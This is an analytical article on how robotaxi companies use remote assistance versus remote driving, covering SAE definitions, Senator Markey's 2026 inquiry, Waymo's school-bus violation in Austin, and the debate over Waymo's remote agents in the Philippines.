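The terms "remote assistance" and "remote driving" come from J3016, the SAE standard that sets out the six levels of automation. SAE added both terms in 2021. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the committee's chair called the distinction between them "one of the thorniest issues that we tackled".

SAE International's *J3016* (2021) defines remote assistance as information or advice that a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle so that it can continue its trip. The help is "event-driven", meaning it responds to a particular situation the vehicle's driving system can't manage. The system performs the whole dynamic driving task throughout. The person may give the car a revised goal or task, but SAE treats choosing its destination as a separate job, called dispatching, even when the same person does both.

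In remote driving, a person who isn't at the car's own controls performs "part or all" of the dynamic driving task in real time. This includes the fallback, which means taking over or bringing the car to a safe stop after something fails. The remote driver watches for hazards and has the authority to overrule the automated system on steering and speed. Many people call this teleoperation, but SAE avoids the word because writers use it to mean different things.

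The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, the industry group that wrote the best practice on safety cases, published one on remote assistance in November 2023. AVSC (2023) describes remote assistance as guidance, suggestions or recommendations "without direct control of the vehicle". AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* gives an example from the document. Construction equipment blocks a lane, and temporary markings lead onto the shoulder, where the car isn't normally allowed to drive. The car sends an assistant its sensor data and a request for confirmation. The assistant looks at the images and confirms that the car may proceed, and the car follows the markings by itself.

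The same article calls remote assistance "non-safety critical", because the assistant has no duty to notice a danger and step in. Koopman told the outlet that frequent calls for help might be an economic problem but not a safety problem, and that the danger was a confused car that didn't call.

SAE issued a new edition of the standard in September 2026, but the companies and investigators discussed here relied on the 2021 definitions. According to its summary, the new edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), "is not a safety standard", so a company can meet the definition of remote assistance and still do it badly.

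### Between advice and driving

| What the remote person does | Example | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a question | Tells the car whether it is looking at a school bus | Usually assistance, although recognizing objects is part of driving |
| Approves a maneuver | Lets the car use the shoulder to get around construction | Assistance, if the car still checks that the way is clear |
| Draws a path | Marks a route around a blocked lane | Assistance, if the car follows the path by itself |
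| Nudges a stopped car | Prompts it to creep forward a few feet | Depends on who watches for obstacles |
| Steers, brakes and accelerates | Drives the car out of a dangerous spot | Remote driving |

It is hard to say whether a person who only answers a question is assisting or driving. SAE lists recognizing and classifying objects among the subtasks of driving, and a person who performs part of the driving task in real time is a remote driver. Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues (2021) noticed the problem in *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems*, which compares the terms used by companies, researchers and governments. They reasoned that an assistant may classify an object but can't pass the classification to the car, because classifying is the car's job. They found it unclear where to place systems that let the assistant pass it on, and grouped them with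 remote assistance.

In SAE's example of remote assistance, a car stops for a large object in its lane. An assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and instructs the car to proceed. The example narrowly avoids the difficulty of separating assistance from driving, because the assistant classifies the object but sends the car only an instruction. Waymo's cars sometimes request the classification itself.

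Paths are hard to classify for a similar reason. SAE's definition of the driving task excludes choosing destinations and waypoints but includes planning maneuvers. Setting a waypoint two miles away is part of choosing a route, but setting a series of waypoints a few feet apart to lead the car around a cone looks a lot like planning a maneuver. SAE still counts providing a new path around construction as assistance, because the car drives itself along it.

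The standard's closest example to nudging is a car that parks itself while its owner stands outside and holds down a button on the key fob. SAE calls the owner a remote driver, even though the owner never touches the steering wheel, because he or she is watching the car's path and will release the button if a dog runs in front of the car. By that reasoning, a person who nudges a robotaxi is driving it if that person is responsible for noticing obstacles in its path.

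So the practical test is who watches the road from moment to moment and who makes the final decision about how the car moves. Influencing the car's movement doesn't by itself make someone its remote driver. A robotaxi may obey a police officer who tells drivers over a loudspeaker to ignore a stop sign, but SAE doesn't count the officer as its remote driver.

Other bodies define remote driving differently. The British vocabulary in BSI (2023) also includes monitoring a car in order to make an immediate, safety-critical intervention, so someone watching a screen, ready to press a stop button, is already driving. A working group on United Nations rules had trouble agreeing on terms. A proposal listed as UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would replace a passage recording that lack of consensus with a statement that this is "a developing area".

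### Markey's investigation

On February 3, 2026, the day before the hearing, Senator Markey wrote to Waymo, Tesla, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Zoox and the driverless-truck company Aurora. He asked what their remote operators may do, whether they ever drive, how often they step in, and whether they had played a part in any crash or near-miss (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). He wrote that the difference between operating a vehicle and giving its software specific directions "can be difficult to discern", and the cases of nudging and path-drawing support his point.

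Aurora and Waymo replied by Markey's deadline of February 17. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox dated their replies March 3, and Tesla answered on March 26. Markey's office released the seven letters in one file that begins with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026).

Markey published his findings on March 31 in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). He criticizes all seven companies for withholding how often their operators step in, and Waymo for its overseas staff. He also doubts that the cars really ignore dangerous advice. The same day, his office announced that he had asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices and was working on legislation (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

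### How a Waymo request works

Ryan McNamara, Waymo's global head of operations, wrote the company's reply and described a request from start to finish.

1. The car meets something ambiguous and sends a request. It may do so even when it could confidently proceed, as an extra precaution.
2. Waymo's system matches the request with a free agent who holds a certification for that type of question. The agent's account opens only the tools that the certification covers.
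3. The car stays in control and keeps making decisions from what its sensors show. In the "vast majority" of cases, it settles the question before the agent answers.
4. If the car still needs help, the agent reviews the scene and replies. On average, the time from request to reply is "a matter of seconds", including transmission.
5. The car compares the advice with current conditions and uses it, delays it or rejects it. The agent returns to a pool and takes the next request, which may come from any car.

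Some requests have little to do with driving, such as checking whether a passenger has left the car dirty. Others are for a path around an obstacle. McNamara pointed to a video in which a Waymo receives a suggested route but waits because a cyclist is about to ride through it. Once the road clears, the car backs up to make room, then merges back into the road at the agent's suggestion.

This is a good example of the arrangement working. The agent can see that a route makes sense, and the car, which tracks the cyclist continuously, times the maneuver. McNamara added that agents don't help with avoiding collisions in real time, which no one who needs seconds to answer could do.

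Markey had compared remote agents with aircraft dispatchers, who share responsibility with the captain for planning a flight. McNamara, a former Navy pilot, objected that dispatchers follow a flight throughout, while Waymo's agents see a car only when it requests help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) repeated the objection for the public. People often miss this distinction. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, for example, described the agents as "overseeing" the robotaxis.

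It is a weaker answer to Markey's underlying point that aviation regulates its dispatchers, while nobody regulates these agents in the same way. Pharmacists don't watch their customers all day either, but states license them because a wrong answer can hurt somebody.

The "vast majority" in the third step means that agents have no effect on most requests. But the requests an agent does answer are the ones the car couldn't settle in time, so they probably include the hardest. A high share of questions the car answers itself is therefore little evidence of how much an agent's advice matters when the car uses it.

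McNamara also simplified what happens after a crash. He wrote that a Waymo will pull over when it detects a collision, whether or not an agent confirms it. According to the NTSB, the car in Santa Monica stayed in its lane until an agent directed it to the curb. Staying in the lane was safer, as the Cruise crash of 2023 had shown. Waymo may well have programmed that exception, but McNamara didn't mention one in the letter.

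### The Event Response Team

Waymo reserves its most complex remote work for the Event Response Team, its most senior agents, who are all in the United States. They respond to collisions, speak with riders and police, collect information for reports to regulators, and arrange towing. A human driver would do much of this after getting out of the car.

The team also has a tool that comes closer to driving than anything else in Waymo's letter. If a car has stopped partly in a lane beside the shoulder of a high-speed road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, for a short distance and at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 17, 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

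At 2 mph, a car covers about 3 feet per second, so a 30-foot move takes about ten seconds. The tool is sensible, because a car moving that slowly can stop almost at once and a robotaxi stopped in a freeway lane is in serious danger of being hit. McNamara did not say whether the automated system keeps looking for obstacles during the move and can refuse to continue. If it does, the agent is suggesting a short, slow path. If the agent has to do the watching, the agent is driving remotely, like the owner with the key fob.

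McNamara wrote in the same answer that no human at Waymo can start driving a car remotely. That may be true under SAE's definition, but he didn't give enough information to confirm it.

### The audit of the program

TÜV SÜD, which audited Waymo's safety-case program, also audited the company's remote assistance. The auditors looked at training and daily work, spent several days at one of the sites, and examined whether the agents' activities counted as assistance or driving. They concluded that Waymo's policies and practices followed the consortium's 2023 best practice. McNamara wrote that, to Waymo's knowledge, no other company had undergone such an audit.

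The audit is the best outside evidence that Waymo's agents don't drive the cars. An auditor who sits beside agents for several days would notice a steering wheel, and would probably notice an agent steering with a keyboard. Waymo commissioned the audit voluntarily, and none of the other six companies told Markey that it had commissioned one.

The audit is much weaker evidence that the agents' answers are correct. The consortium's document defines remote assistance and offers training suggestions "to be considered", so a company can follow it without meeting any particular standard of accuracy. Like the consortium's safety-case document, it comes from the industry. Interiano wrote that Aurora, a consortium member, "led the charge" to create the definitions.

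Waymo scores its agents on correctness and speed, reviews samples of their work, and withdraws an agent's certification after a mistake until the agent has retrained. So it presumably knows how often its agents are wrong on each type of question, but it didn't give Markey those figures. They would be more useful than the audit, particularly since agents judged partly on speed have a reason to hurry.

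In August 2026, the consortium published a second best practice, on training and human factors for remote assistants, which covers how companies should qualify and assess these workers (AVSC, 2026). Waymo's 2025 audit predates this document, so it couldn't have tested the program against it.

### Seven programs compared

The companies' letters describe broadly similar work, with one clear exception.

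| Company | What remote staff can do | Can they drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give a truck information or advice when it asks | No |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices, or approve ones the car proposes | No |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan, suggest another path, or direct it to move or stop | No |
| Nuro | Give "limited, structured input" in unusual situations | No |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, nudge the car forward or back, reboot its systems, or take direct control | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
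| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths; senior agents can prompt a 2 mph move | No, according to Waymo |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | No |

The companies use different terms for some similar work. Motional told Markey that it doesn't use remote assistance operators, but it described "Remote Vehicle Assistance" agents who approve plans and suggest paths. Zoox wrote that its "TeleGuidance tacticians" monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until a car asks for help. That is remote assistance under SAE's definition, but its classification under the British one would depend on whether Zoox expects tacticians to act when they see trouble coming.

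According to May Mobility's letter, its agents can approve choices that take the car outside its "pre-approved driving behavior", so people authorize exceptions to the car's ordinary rules. The car in the consortium's construction example needs the same kind of approval before it drives on the shoulder. It still drives itself, but it would have stayed where it was without that approval.

Markey had also asked for details of any crash, disengagement or near-miss in which remote assistance played a part. Only Motional answered directly, saying there had been none. Aurora repeated that its specialists don't operate the trucks, Zoox pointed to its public crash reports, Nuro gave no specific answer, and Tesla left the question out of its reply. May Mobility and Waymo called the information confidential.

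In its March 26 letter about the robotaxi service in Austin, Tesla wrote that its cars "are not remotely driven under normal operations", but that in rare cases an operator may take temporary control as a last resort. That exception is remote driving by any definition. The car's software has to grant access, and the car must be going no faster than 2 mph when the operator takes over and no faster than 10 mph while the operator drives. Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla wrote that operators begin direct control only from a standstill, so it may treat anything up to 2 mph as stationary.

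Tesla's reason is much like Waymo's for its 2 mph tool. A stopped car may be in what Tesla calls a "compromising position", and moving it remotely is quicker than sending somebody. Tesla's cap is five times as high, at 10 mph (about 15 feet per second), and its operators control the car directly instead of through a prompt with fixed steering angles. That makes the Tesla system more useful for clearing an intersection but more dangerous if the operator's picture is poor or late. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, a 2025 paper, sensibly argues that the choice between remote assistance and remote driving should depend on the particular uses and on the conditions in which the cars operate.

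A car that a person can drive remotely might not count as Level 4, based on an example the chair of SAE's committee gave Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021). In the example, a double-parked vehicle blocks a robotaxi's lane, and the only way past crosses a double yellow line. If a person in the operations center steers the robotaxi around with a joystick, the chair said, that is remote driving and the vehicle is Level 3. If the person sends instructions and the car makes the pass itself, it is Level 4.

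But the standard also describes a Level 4 delivery vehicle that breaks down, parks itself at the roadside, and returns to its yard under a remote driver's control. The two examples are compatible if the test is whether the car can reach a safe stop without human help. Tesla's use of remote driving as a last resort can pass that test, because SAE accepts even a stop in a travel lane as a minimal risk condition. A Tesla that regularly needed a remote driver to get past double-parked vehicles would be much harder to call Level 4.

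Tesla also wrote that, when a car asks for help, its operators "are responsible for ensuring safe trip progression". No other company gave its remote staff that much responsibility. Tesla's description fits poorly with the industry's position that remote assistance isn't safety-critical, although it may be more honest.

### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

The companies assured Markey that a bad answer from a remote agent can do little harm, because the car won't act on unsafe advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not follow guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". McNamara wrote that a Waymo can reject any guidance it classifies as unsafe. Waymo's violation in Austin on January 12, 2026, is the only detailed public test of that claim.

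According to the NTSB, the Waymo stopped for the bus and sent a query to an agent in Novi, Michigan, about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove on.

All of this is remote assistance under SAE's definition, and the NTSB uses the same term. Nobody took control of the car, which could have rejected the answer but didn't.

That power was unlikely to help here. A car can check a suggested path with its own sensors, as the Waymo in the video did when it waited for the cyclist. But it can't check an answer that way, because it asked only after its sensors had left the matter in doubt. Nothing was blocking the lane beside the bus, so a check for obstacles would have found it clear. The danger was a child hidden behind the bus, which that check couldn't rule out.

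The Austin case is consistent with McNamara's more specific statement, that Waymo designed its cars to refuse unsafe *path* suggestions, but it contradicts the broader assurance. Markey's report was right that the case casts doubt on that assurance.

It seems unlikely that the agent lacked a US driver's license or saw an outdated picture, two possibilities the report also raised. The agent was in Michigan, and the car waited long enough for several vehicles to go by, so a delay of a fraction of a second wouldn't have hidden the signals. It seems more plausible that the agent had a poor camera angle, looked too quickly or misread the question. The prompt combined two questions, whether this was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so the one-word reply doesn't show which one the agent got wrong. The NTSB hasn't said what the agent saw or determined a probable cause.

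How much an answer should count depends on how reliable the person giving it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car's sensors put the chance that the bus is loading children at 70 percent, and that agents get such questions wrong one time in 20. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the odds that the bus is loading after the agent says no:

(0.70 / 0.30) × (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 0.12

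Those odds equal a probability of about 11 percent, which is far too high for driving past a school bus. If a second agent also said no, the probability would fall to about 0.6 percent, provided the two agents' mistakes were independent. They might not be if both agents were looking at the same bad image.

Software that accepts a remote agent's reply as fact, rather than weighing it like data from an imperfect sensor, leaves the decision to the agent, regardless of what the company wrote in its letter about who is in control. The NTSB hasn't reported whether Waymo's software weighed the reply or accepted it as fact, but the car drove on after a single "No".

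The case also undermines the idea that remote assistance can't affect safety. Koopman warned in 2023 about cars that fail to call for help. The Waymo in Austin had stopped, as the law requires, and called for help, but the help made things worse. If the agent in Novi had never replied, the car would probably have gone on waiting for the bus. Aurora told Markey that a truck's safety shouldn't suffer if nobody answers its request, because the truck will carry out a safe maneuver by itself. That is a good rule, and Waymo has a similar one for lost connections, but it applies only when no reply comes.

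One case can't show how often this happens. Waymo's agents may answer thousands of such questions correctly for each one they get wrong, and without them, some cars would stay stuck behind parked, unattended school buses. But Waymo could have said more. McNamara wrote to Markey five weeks after the violation and didn't mention it. An illegal pass without a collision may not have fit Markey's question about crashes and near-misses, and the NTSB restricts what companies may reveal about an open investigation. Still, McNamara assured Markey in the letter that the car could reject bad advice, and two weeks later the NTSB published an example of a Waymo car following bad advice.

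If a remote agent gives a car bad advice, Waymo can't blame an outsider the way a driver could if a police officer wrongly waved them through. Waymo chose the question, trained or supervised the person who answered it, and decided how much the car would rely on the answer. Calling the agent an adviser therefore doesn't settle who is to blame. Smith's argument at the hearing that the company is the driver fits this case better than either of SAE's terms.

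Waymo could make such mistakes rarer by letting a single agent's answer make a car more cautious around a school bus, but never less cautious. Before driving on, the car would need to detect the stop arm folding or get the same answer from a second agent. Cars would wait longer and agents would have more work, which could make gridlock like that of the San Francisco power failure more likely. At an ordinary bus stop, though, waiting usually takes less than a minute.

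## Does it matter that some agents work in the Philippines?

The agent who wrongly told a Waymo in Austin that a school bus had no active signals was in Michigan, but the news from the Senate hearing three weeks later was that other agents were in the Philippines. Senator Markey objected to the use of overseas agents, citing delay, licensing, security, privacy and jobs. Distance adds very little delay, and a US license would prove less than he suggests. The security and privacy objections are harder to dismiss because they depend partly on which country's laws and courts cover the agents.

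### What Peña told Markey

Markey first asked what the agents do. "They provide guidance," Peña said. "They do not remotely drive the vehicles." He said the car sends a request for help in certain situations but still controls the dynamic driving task, so the agent's reply is "just one additional input". Markey asked whether a human still helped the car through difficult driving situations, and Peña said yes, according to The Blaze.

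The Daily Caller News Foundation reports that Peña told Markey that Waymo had agents both in the United States and abroad and, when Markey asked which countries, named the Philippines. When Markey asked what share worked overseas, Peña replied, "I just don't have that number." Markey called the admission "fairly shocking" and the use of overseas agents "completely unacceptable".

His reasons, as quoted by Futurism, were that the information agents receive could be out of date, that the arrangement could create "tremendous cybersecurity vulnerabilities", and that nobody knew whether the agents had US driver's licenses. He also said it was one thing for Uber or Lyft to replace a taxi, but "another thing when the jobs just go completely overseas".

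Peña did not say at the hearing how many of Waymo's agents worked in the Philippines, which made the arrangement sound more secretive than it needed to. The question was predictable, because Markey's letter to Waymo, dated the day before, had asked how many agents the company had and where they worked. Waymo told Markey 13 days after the hearing that about half of its agents worked in the Philippines.

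### From "guidance" to "control"

Some coverage reported nearly the opposite of what Peña had said. The widely shared headline *It Turns Out Waymos Are Being Controlled by Workers in the Philippines*, still used by Briefly, came from Futurism. Futurism's article now has a milder headline, but its web address still includes the word "controlled". TechSpot's *Waymo Admits That Its Autopilot Is Often Just Guys from the Philippines* (Sims, 2026) had a subtitle about "remote drivers". Peña had denied that the agents drive and hadn't told Markey how often they help, so neither "remote drivers" nor "often" came from his testimony.

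The Daily Dot was more accurate in *“Fully autonomous” until it isn’t*, writing in the headline that workers step in "to guide robotaxis sometimes". A writer for The Verge who had watched the whole hearing published a rebuttal, which also appears on TechYes as *No, remote operators in the Philippines are not ‘controlling’ Waymo robotaxis* (2026).

Koopman made a more serious criticism in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*. He thought Peña had chosen words that denied full remote control without denying that agents do some of the driving. He argued that being "in charge" of a task is different from performing all of it, and that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to a car's computer. In his view, an agent who tells the car what color a traffic light is does part of the driving. He suggested that a Waymo might drop to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds whenever it asks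 for help.

Koopman is right that Peña's answer didn't address the hard case, in which an agent identifies something the car couldn't. His comparison with a pedal is less convincing, because a driver adjusts a pedal continuously while watching the road, whereas an agent replies once, several seconds after the car sends a request. Level 2 doesn't fit well either, because it requires a person to supervise the road, and Waymo's agents don't. His best point is that the label matters less than whether the car and the agent are safe enough together, which applies to agents in any country.

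### Who the agents are

McNamara wrote to Markey on February 17 that Waymo has four remote assistance centers: one in Arizona, one in Michigan and two in Philippine cities that he didn't name. He said that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any given time, and that roughly half of the agents are in the Philippines. The rest, including the whole Event Response Team, are in the United States.

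The figure of 70 is the number of agents working at once, not the total employed, as Hawkins (2026) clarified in a correction to a news story. Waymo hasn't published the total, but its shifts allow a rough estimate. Three shifts a day make 21 a week, and a full-time worker covers five of them, so each position needs about 4.2 people. Seventy positions would need about 290 people, before allowing for vacations and training. If half of them are in the Philippines, about 150 people work there.

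The Philippine agents work through outside vendors, under what McNamara called "direct Waymo supervision". The vendors' supervisors help agents in real time and check samples of their work together with Waymo's program managers. McNamara listed these requirements for agents abroad:

- a valid driver's license that the Philippine Land Transportation Office recognizes, which Waymo checks continuously
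- a clean driving record
- English at level B2 or better on the European scale, which is upper intermediate
- a drug test before hiring and further drug and alcohol tests afterward
- training in the road rules of the places where the cars drive
- retraining every six months

He also described screening for agents generally, including a criminal background check, five years without driving offenses, and tests of color vision and spatial recognition. Every three months, 45 percent of agents take a random drug and alcohol test. If each selection is independent, about 9 percent of agents would go a year without a test. Markey had complained in his February letter that no federal or state law explicitly requires these workers to be sober, so Waymo's testing went beyond its legal duty.

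McNamara said that Waymo uses several sites so that the service can run around the clock and keep running if it loses a center. CleanTechnica's *Waymo’s Remote Operations Strategy Highlights Why the Philippines is a Critical Hub* (2026) similarly emphasizes that a robotaxi network needs continuous support across cities and time zones. The time difference helps, because in winter a shift from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. in California is 1 p.m. to 10 p.m. in Manila, so agents there can cover the American night during their afternoon and evening. But if half the agents on duty are in the Philippines at all hours, other agents there must work through their own night to cover the American day. Lower wages are presumably another attraction, though the letter doesn't mention them.

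### Delay

At the hearing, Markey said the agents "may need to intervene in a split second" when a car meets an unknown danger, according to SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars*. His letter the day before argued more carefully that the scene may have changed by the time an agent acts on a picture, and that weather or a natural disaster can slow or break a long-distance connection.

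Waymo's median one-way latency, the time data takes to travel between the car and the agent, is about 150 milliseconds for its US centers and 250 milliseconds for those abroad, a difference of a tenth of a second. A car travels about 37 feet per second at 25 mph and about 95 feet per second at 65 mph. The last row of this table assumes, for illustration, that an agent takes five seconds to answer.

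| Time | What it represents | Distance at 25 mph | Distance at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | Extra delay from the Philippines, one way | 3.7 feet | 9.5 feet |
| 0.2 seconds | Extra delay there and back, if both directions are equally slow | 7.3 feet | 19 feet |
| 5 seconds | A complete answer from a US center | 183 feet | 477 feet |

Waymo says only that its agents take "a matter of seconds" to answer on average. If a complete answer takes 5 seconds from Michigan, the same agent would take about 5.2 seconds from the Philippines, or 4 percent longer. A car on a freeway would travel more than the length of a football field before either answer arrived, though a car that had stopped to wait, as the one in Austin had, would stay where it was. An agent in either place would be too slow to prevent a crash in a split second, which is why Waymo leaves collision avoidance to the car.

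The extra tenth of a second of delay matters more when an agent needs a very recent view, such as when a stopped car has to move while people walk around it. Even then, most of the delay is the agent's thinking time, and the car has to check for anyone who has stepped into its path since the picture was taken. Waymo also keeps its most delicate remote task, prompting a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, with the Event Response Team in the United States. At that speed, a car moves about 3.5 inches in a tenth of a second.

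McNamara overreached when he told Markey that physical distance matters much less than network distance. As evidence, he noted that Waymo's two US sites have the same latency despite being more than 1,000 miles apart. But light crosses 1,000 miles of optical fiber in about 8 milliseconds, which is too little to notice in a total of 150. Los Angeles is about 7,300 miles from Manila, and even a perfectly direct cable would take 59 milliseconds. Distance alone therefore probably accounts for more than half of the latency gap between Waymo's American and Philippine centers. Markey's office was right to say in its March report that Waymo's own figures undermine McNamara's argument, but that doesn't make the gap dangerous.

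The same report shows that an American office doesn't guarantee a fast connection. Data from Motional's cars takes 300 milliseconds to reach its agents, longer than Waymo's median for the Philippines, though the reply takes only 80. May Mobility, whose agents all work in Ann Arbor, Michigan, reported a usual one-way latency of 100 to 140 milliseconds and a worst case of 500. A limit on latency would address concerns about slow connections better than a rule about location.

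Markey also cites research that found trouble at a delay of 300 milliseconds, a figure from a 2019 paper on remote driving by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues. A remote driver repeatedly steers, sees the result on a screen and corrects it. At 65 mph, that delay means the screen shows the car about 29 feet behind its actual position, so each correction comes late and may be too large. An agent who answers one question doesn't make these continuous corrections.

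In his February letter, Markey used the 300-millisecond finding to warn about remote assistance without explaining this difference. He was more careful in his March report, where he applied the figure to remote driving and acknowledged that no research had identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance. The danger is therefore still unmeasured, but the finding gives no reason to think that 250 milliseconds is too slow for the work Waymo describes.

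A better criticism is that Waymo disclosed only median transmission times, which half of all transmissions exceed, although Markey had also asked for the worst case. McNamara wrote that agents must escalate when latency becomes significant and that the car will look for a safe place to pull over if it can't keep a stable connection. The wait for a free agent can also be far longer than any transmission. During the San Francisco power failure, cars had to wait because agents were overwhelmed, and more agents would have helped regardless of where they worked.

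### A Philippine driver's license

Markey argues that people who influence a car's driving should know the rules of the road where it drives. He says a license shows that someone knows the rules, but a foreign license can't show that they know the US ones. The other companies generally require a US license. The only exceptions his office found were a few Motional agents who can't get one because of a physical disability.

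Waymo says its Philippine agents have licenses and clean records, learn American road rules, and must pass a test for each kind of request before they handle real ones. This is a reasonable answer, because a US license is a poor measure of whether someone can do the job. Each state issues its own licenses, and an agent who passed the exam in Arizona may be advising a car in Georgia. Most states also let tourists drive on a foreign license. The license exam also doesn't test whether someone can judge a street from camera images and answer a prompt correctly.

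Agents licensed abroad could lack knowledge they need in the situations that confuse the car. For example, the American rule that traffic in both directions must often stop for a school bus is unfamiliar in much of the world. An agent who learned the rule in a training course may have to think about a scene that someone who grew up with it may recognize at once. Language could also matter if an agent has to interpret a handwritten detour sign or an ambiguous question. B2 English is good enough for most office work, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent will read every sign or prompt correctly.

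Waymo could largely settle whether location matters by publishing how often agents at each site answer the same types of question correctly. An agent in Michigan made the one documented error that led to a violation, but agents are split about evenly between the United States and the Philippines, and one error is almost no evidence of which group makes more.

### Hostile takeover and foreign law

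In his February letter, Markey warned that hostile actors might seize an overseas center and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". He also argued that overseas workers may fall under foreign laws instead of American cybersecurity and data-protection requirements. Members of Congress outside the committee had similar concerns. Representative Carter asked the Transportation Department to investigate the Philippine agents, citing national security among other reasons, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. The department said it would respond to him.

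Waymo's main defense is that agents have no driver-like control for an attacker to steal. The car sends the questions, an agent's account opens only the tools the agent is certified to use, and the car can reject the reply. McNamara added that agents log in with hardware security keys or similar devices, that Waymo encrypts the connection, and that staff can't bring personal electronics onto the operations floor. In *Tesla and Waymo execs testify before Senate panel*, Peña says nobody can connect to a car's safety-critical systems and drive it remotely.

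If these descriptions are accurate, someone who took over a center couldn't choose a car and drive it into a crowd, which rules out the worst scenario in Markey's letter. But Peña's answer was about the controls, and a remote agent can influence the car's decisions without using them. A hostile agent could deliberately give wrong answers like the one the car in Austin accepted.

An attacker could also do damage by leaving cars' requests for help unanswered. If the Philippine centers stopped work, Waymo would lose about half the agents on duty, and each remaining agent would have roughly twice as many requests until Waymo brought in more staff. Cars that needed help would wait longer, some of them in traffic. McNamara wrote that Waymo automatically reassigns work when a center goes down, which should limit the disruption. The overseas centers also protect the service, because having four sites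 makes it less likely that one storm, power failure or attack will stop all remote assistance.

None of these risks is unique to the Philippines. Someone could also bribe or threaten an agent in Arizona, but American police can investigate a crime there directly, and an American court can order the people involved to testify. In the Philippines, US authorities would need the help of the Philippine government. The country is a US treaty ally, and the federal rule on foreign technology in connected vehicles is aimed at China and Russia. Using vendors also puts another employer between Waymo and the agent, which could make it harder to establish who was responsible.

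Confirmation by a second agent would catch honest mistakes around school buses. It would also help against sabotage if the second agent worked in a different center, because an attacker would need more than one bribed agent or one captured building.

### Passengers' privacy

Remote assistance can involve video, sensor data and sound. In his February letter, Markey warns that these could include views inside the car and conversations with passengers, and asks who has access to them, how long companies keep them and whether passengers know when an agent is involved.

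Waymo gave a fuller answer on security than on privacy. McNamara described encryption, restricted accounts, badge-controlled rooms and the ban on personal devices, which make it harder for an agent to copy what is on the screen. He didn't say in his letter how long Waymo keeps the images, whether the vendors can store any of them, or whether a passenger can tell that someone is looking. Zoox told Markey that its agents have no access to riders' personal information and may not take sensitive information out of the operations center.

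Some agents can probably see inside Waymo's cars. McNamara listed checking whether a car is occupied or clean among the simplest remote assistance tasks, and Peña told Senator Curtis that the cabin has cameras to help riders when they need it. Peña also said that Waymo doesn't share information that identifies its riders. An image of a passenger could identify someone, so it would help to know whether Waymo counts showing such an image to a vendor's employee as sharing.

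A passenger who minds being watched by a stranger may not care which country the stranger is in. Location matters more if something goes wrong. For example, an American whose image leaked could complain to Waymo or a US regulator, but would have a hard time pursuing a vendor or its employee in the Philippines. Waymo could answer much of this objection by publishing what agents can see for each kind of request, who keeps the recordings, and for how long.

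### Jobs sent abroad

Markey said Americans should have these jobs, according to Carscoops. His complaint about jobs going "completely overseas" was too broad, since about half the agents are in the United States. McNamara replied that the agents are a small part of the workforce behind the service. In the cities it serves, Waymo and its contractors also employ mechanics, electricians, security guards, cleaners and the specialists who test the cars.

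Waymo was giving 400,000 rides a week. If a full-time driver gives two rides an hour, or 80 in a 40-hour week, those rides would require about 5,000 drivers. The estimated 150 Philippine jobs equal about 3 percent of that number. Waymo hasn't necessarily replaced 5,000 drivers, since some passengers might otherwise have driven themselves or stayed home. But the larger effect on labor comes from removing the driver, as Senator Moreno pointed out when he told Peña that Waymo was "really taking the labor cost out of your business model".

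But the small number of agents also weakens Waymo's case for keeping the jobs abroad. Suppose an American agent costs $50,000 a year more than a Philippine one, including overhead. Replacing 150 agents would then cost $7.5 million a year, or about 36 cents a ride at 400,000 rides a week. The real figure could easily be half or twice that, but if Waymo can remove a security concern for less than a dollar a ride, cost isn't a good enough reason not to. Keeping centers far apart is a better reason, though Waymo could do much of that within the United States.

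Moving the work to the United States would also take jobs from people in the Philippines, whom nobody at the hearing represented. Those job losses wouldn't affect how safe the cars are, but whether they should count against the move depends on how much weight Congress ought to give to workers in other countries.

### Where the law requires remote staff to be

Since 2019, Florida law has required a "remote human operator" to be in the United States and hold a US license, according to the Florida Senate's *2019 Summary of Legislation Passed* (2019). In his February letter, Markey called Florida the only state with such a requirement, but his source was a 2020 paper.

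Florida's rule may not cover people who only give advice. It appears in the summary alongside provisions on teleoperation systems. An amendment to the 2019 bill defined a remote human operator as someone who "engages or monitors the vehicle from a remote location" (Florida Senate, 2019). Waymo's agents don't monitor the cars, and "engages" more likely refers to switching on the automated system, as it does elsewhere in Florida's statute, than to answering a car's questions. The statute also treats the automated driving system as the operator whenever it is engaged, which favors Waymo (Florida Senate, 2024). McNamara didn't say in the letter whether Waymo sends requests from its Miami cars only to US agents.

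California regulates the training of remote staff, and Zoox told Markey that it follows a DMV rule on such training. Waymo did most of its business in California while openly using agents in the Philippines, which suggests that the state did not forbid the practice in February 2026.

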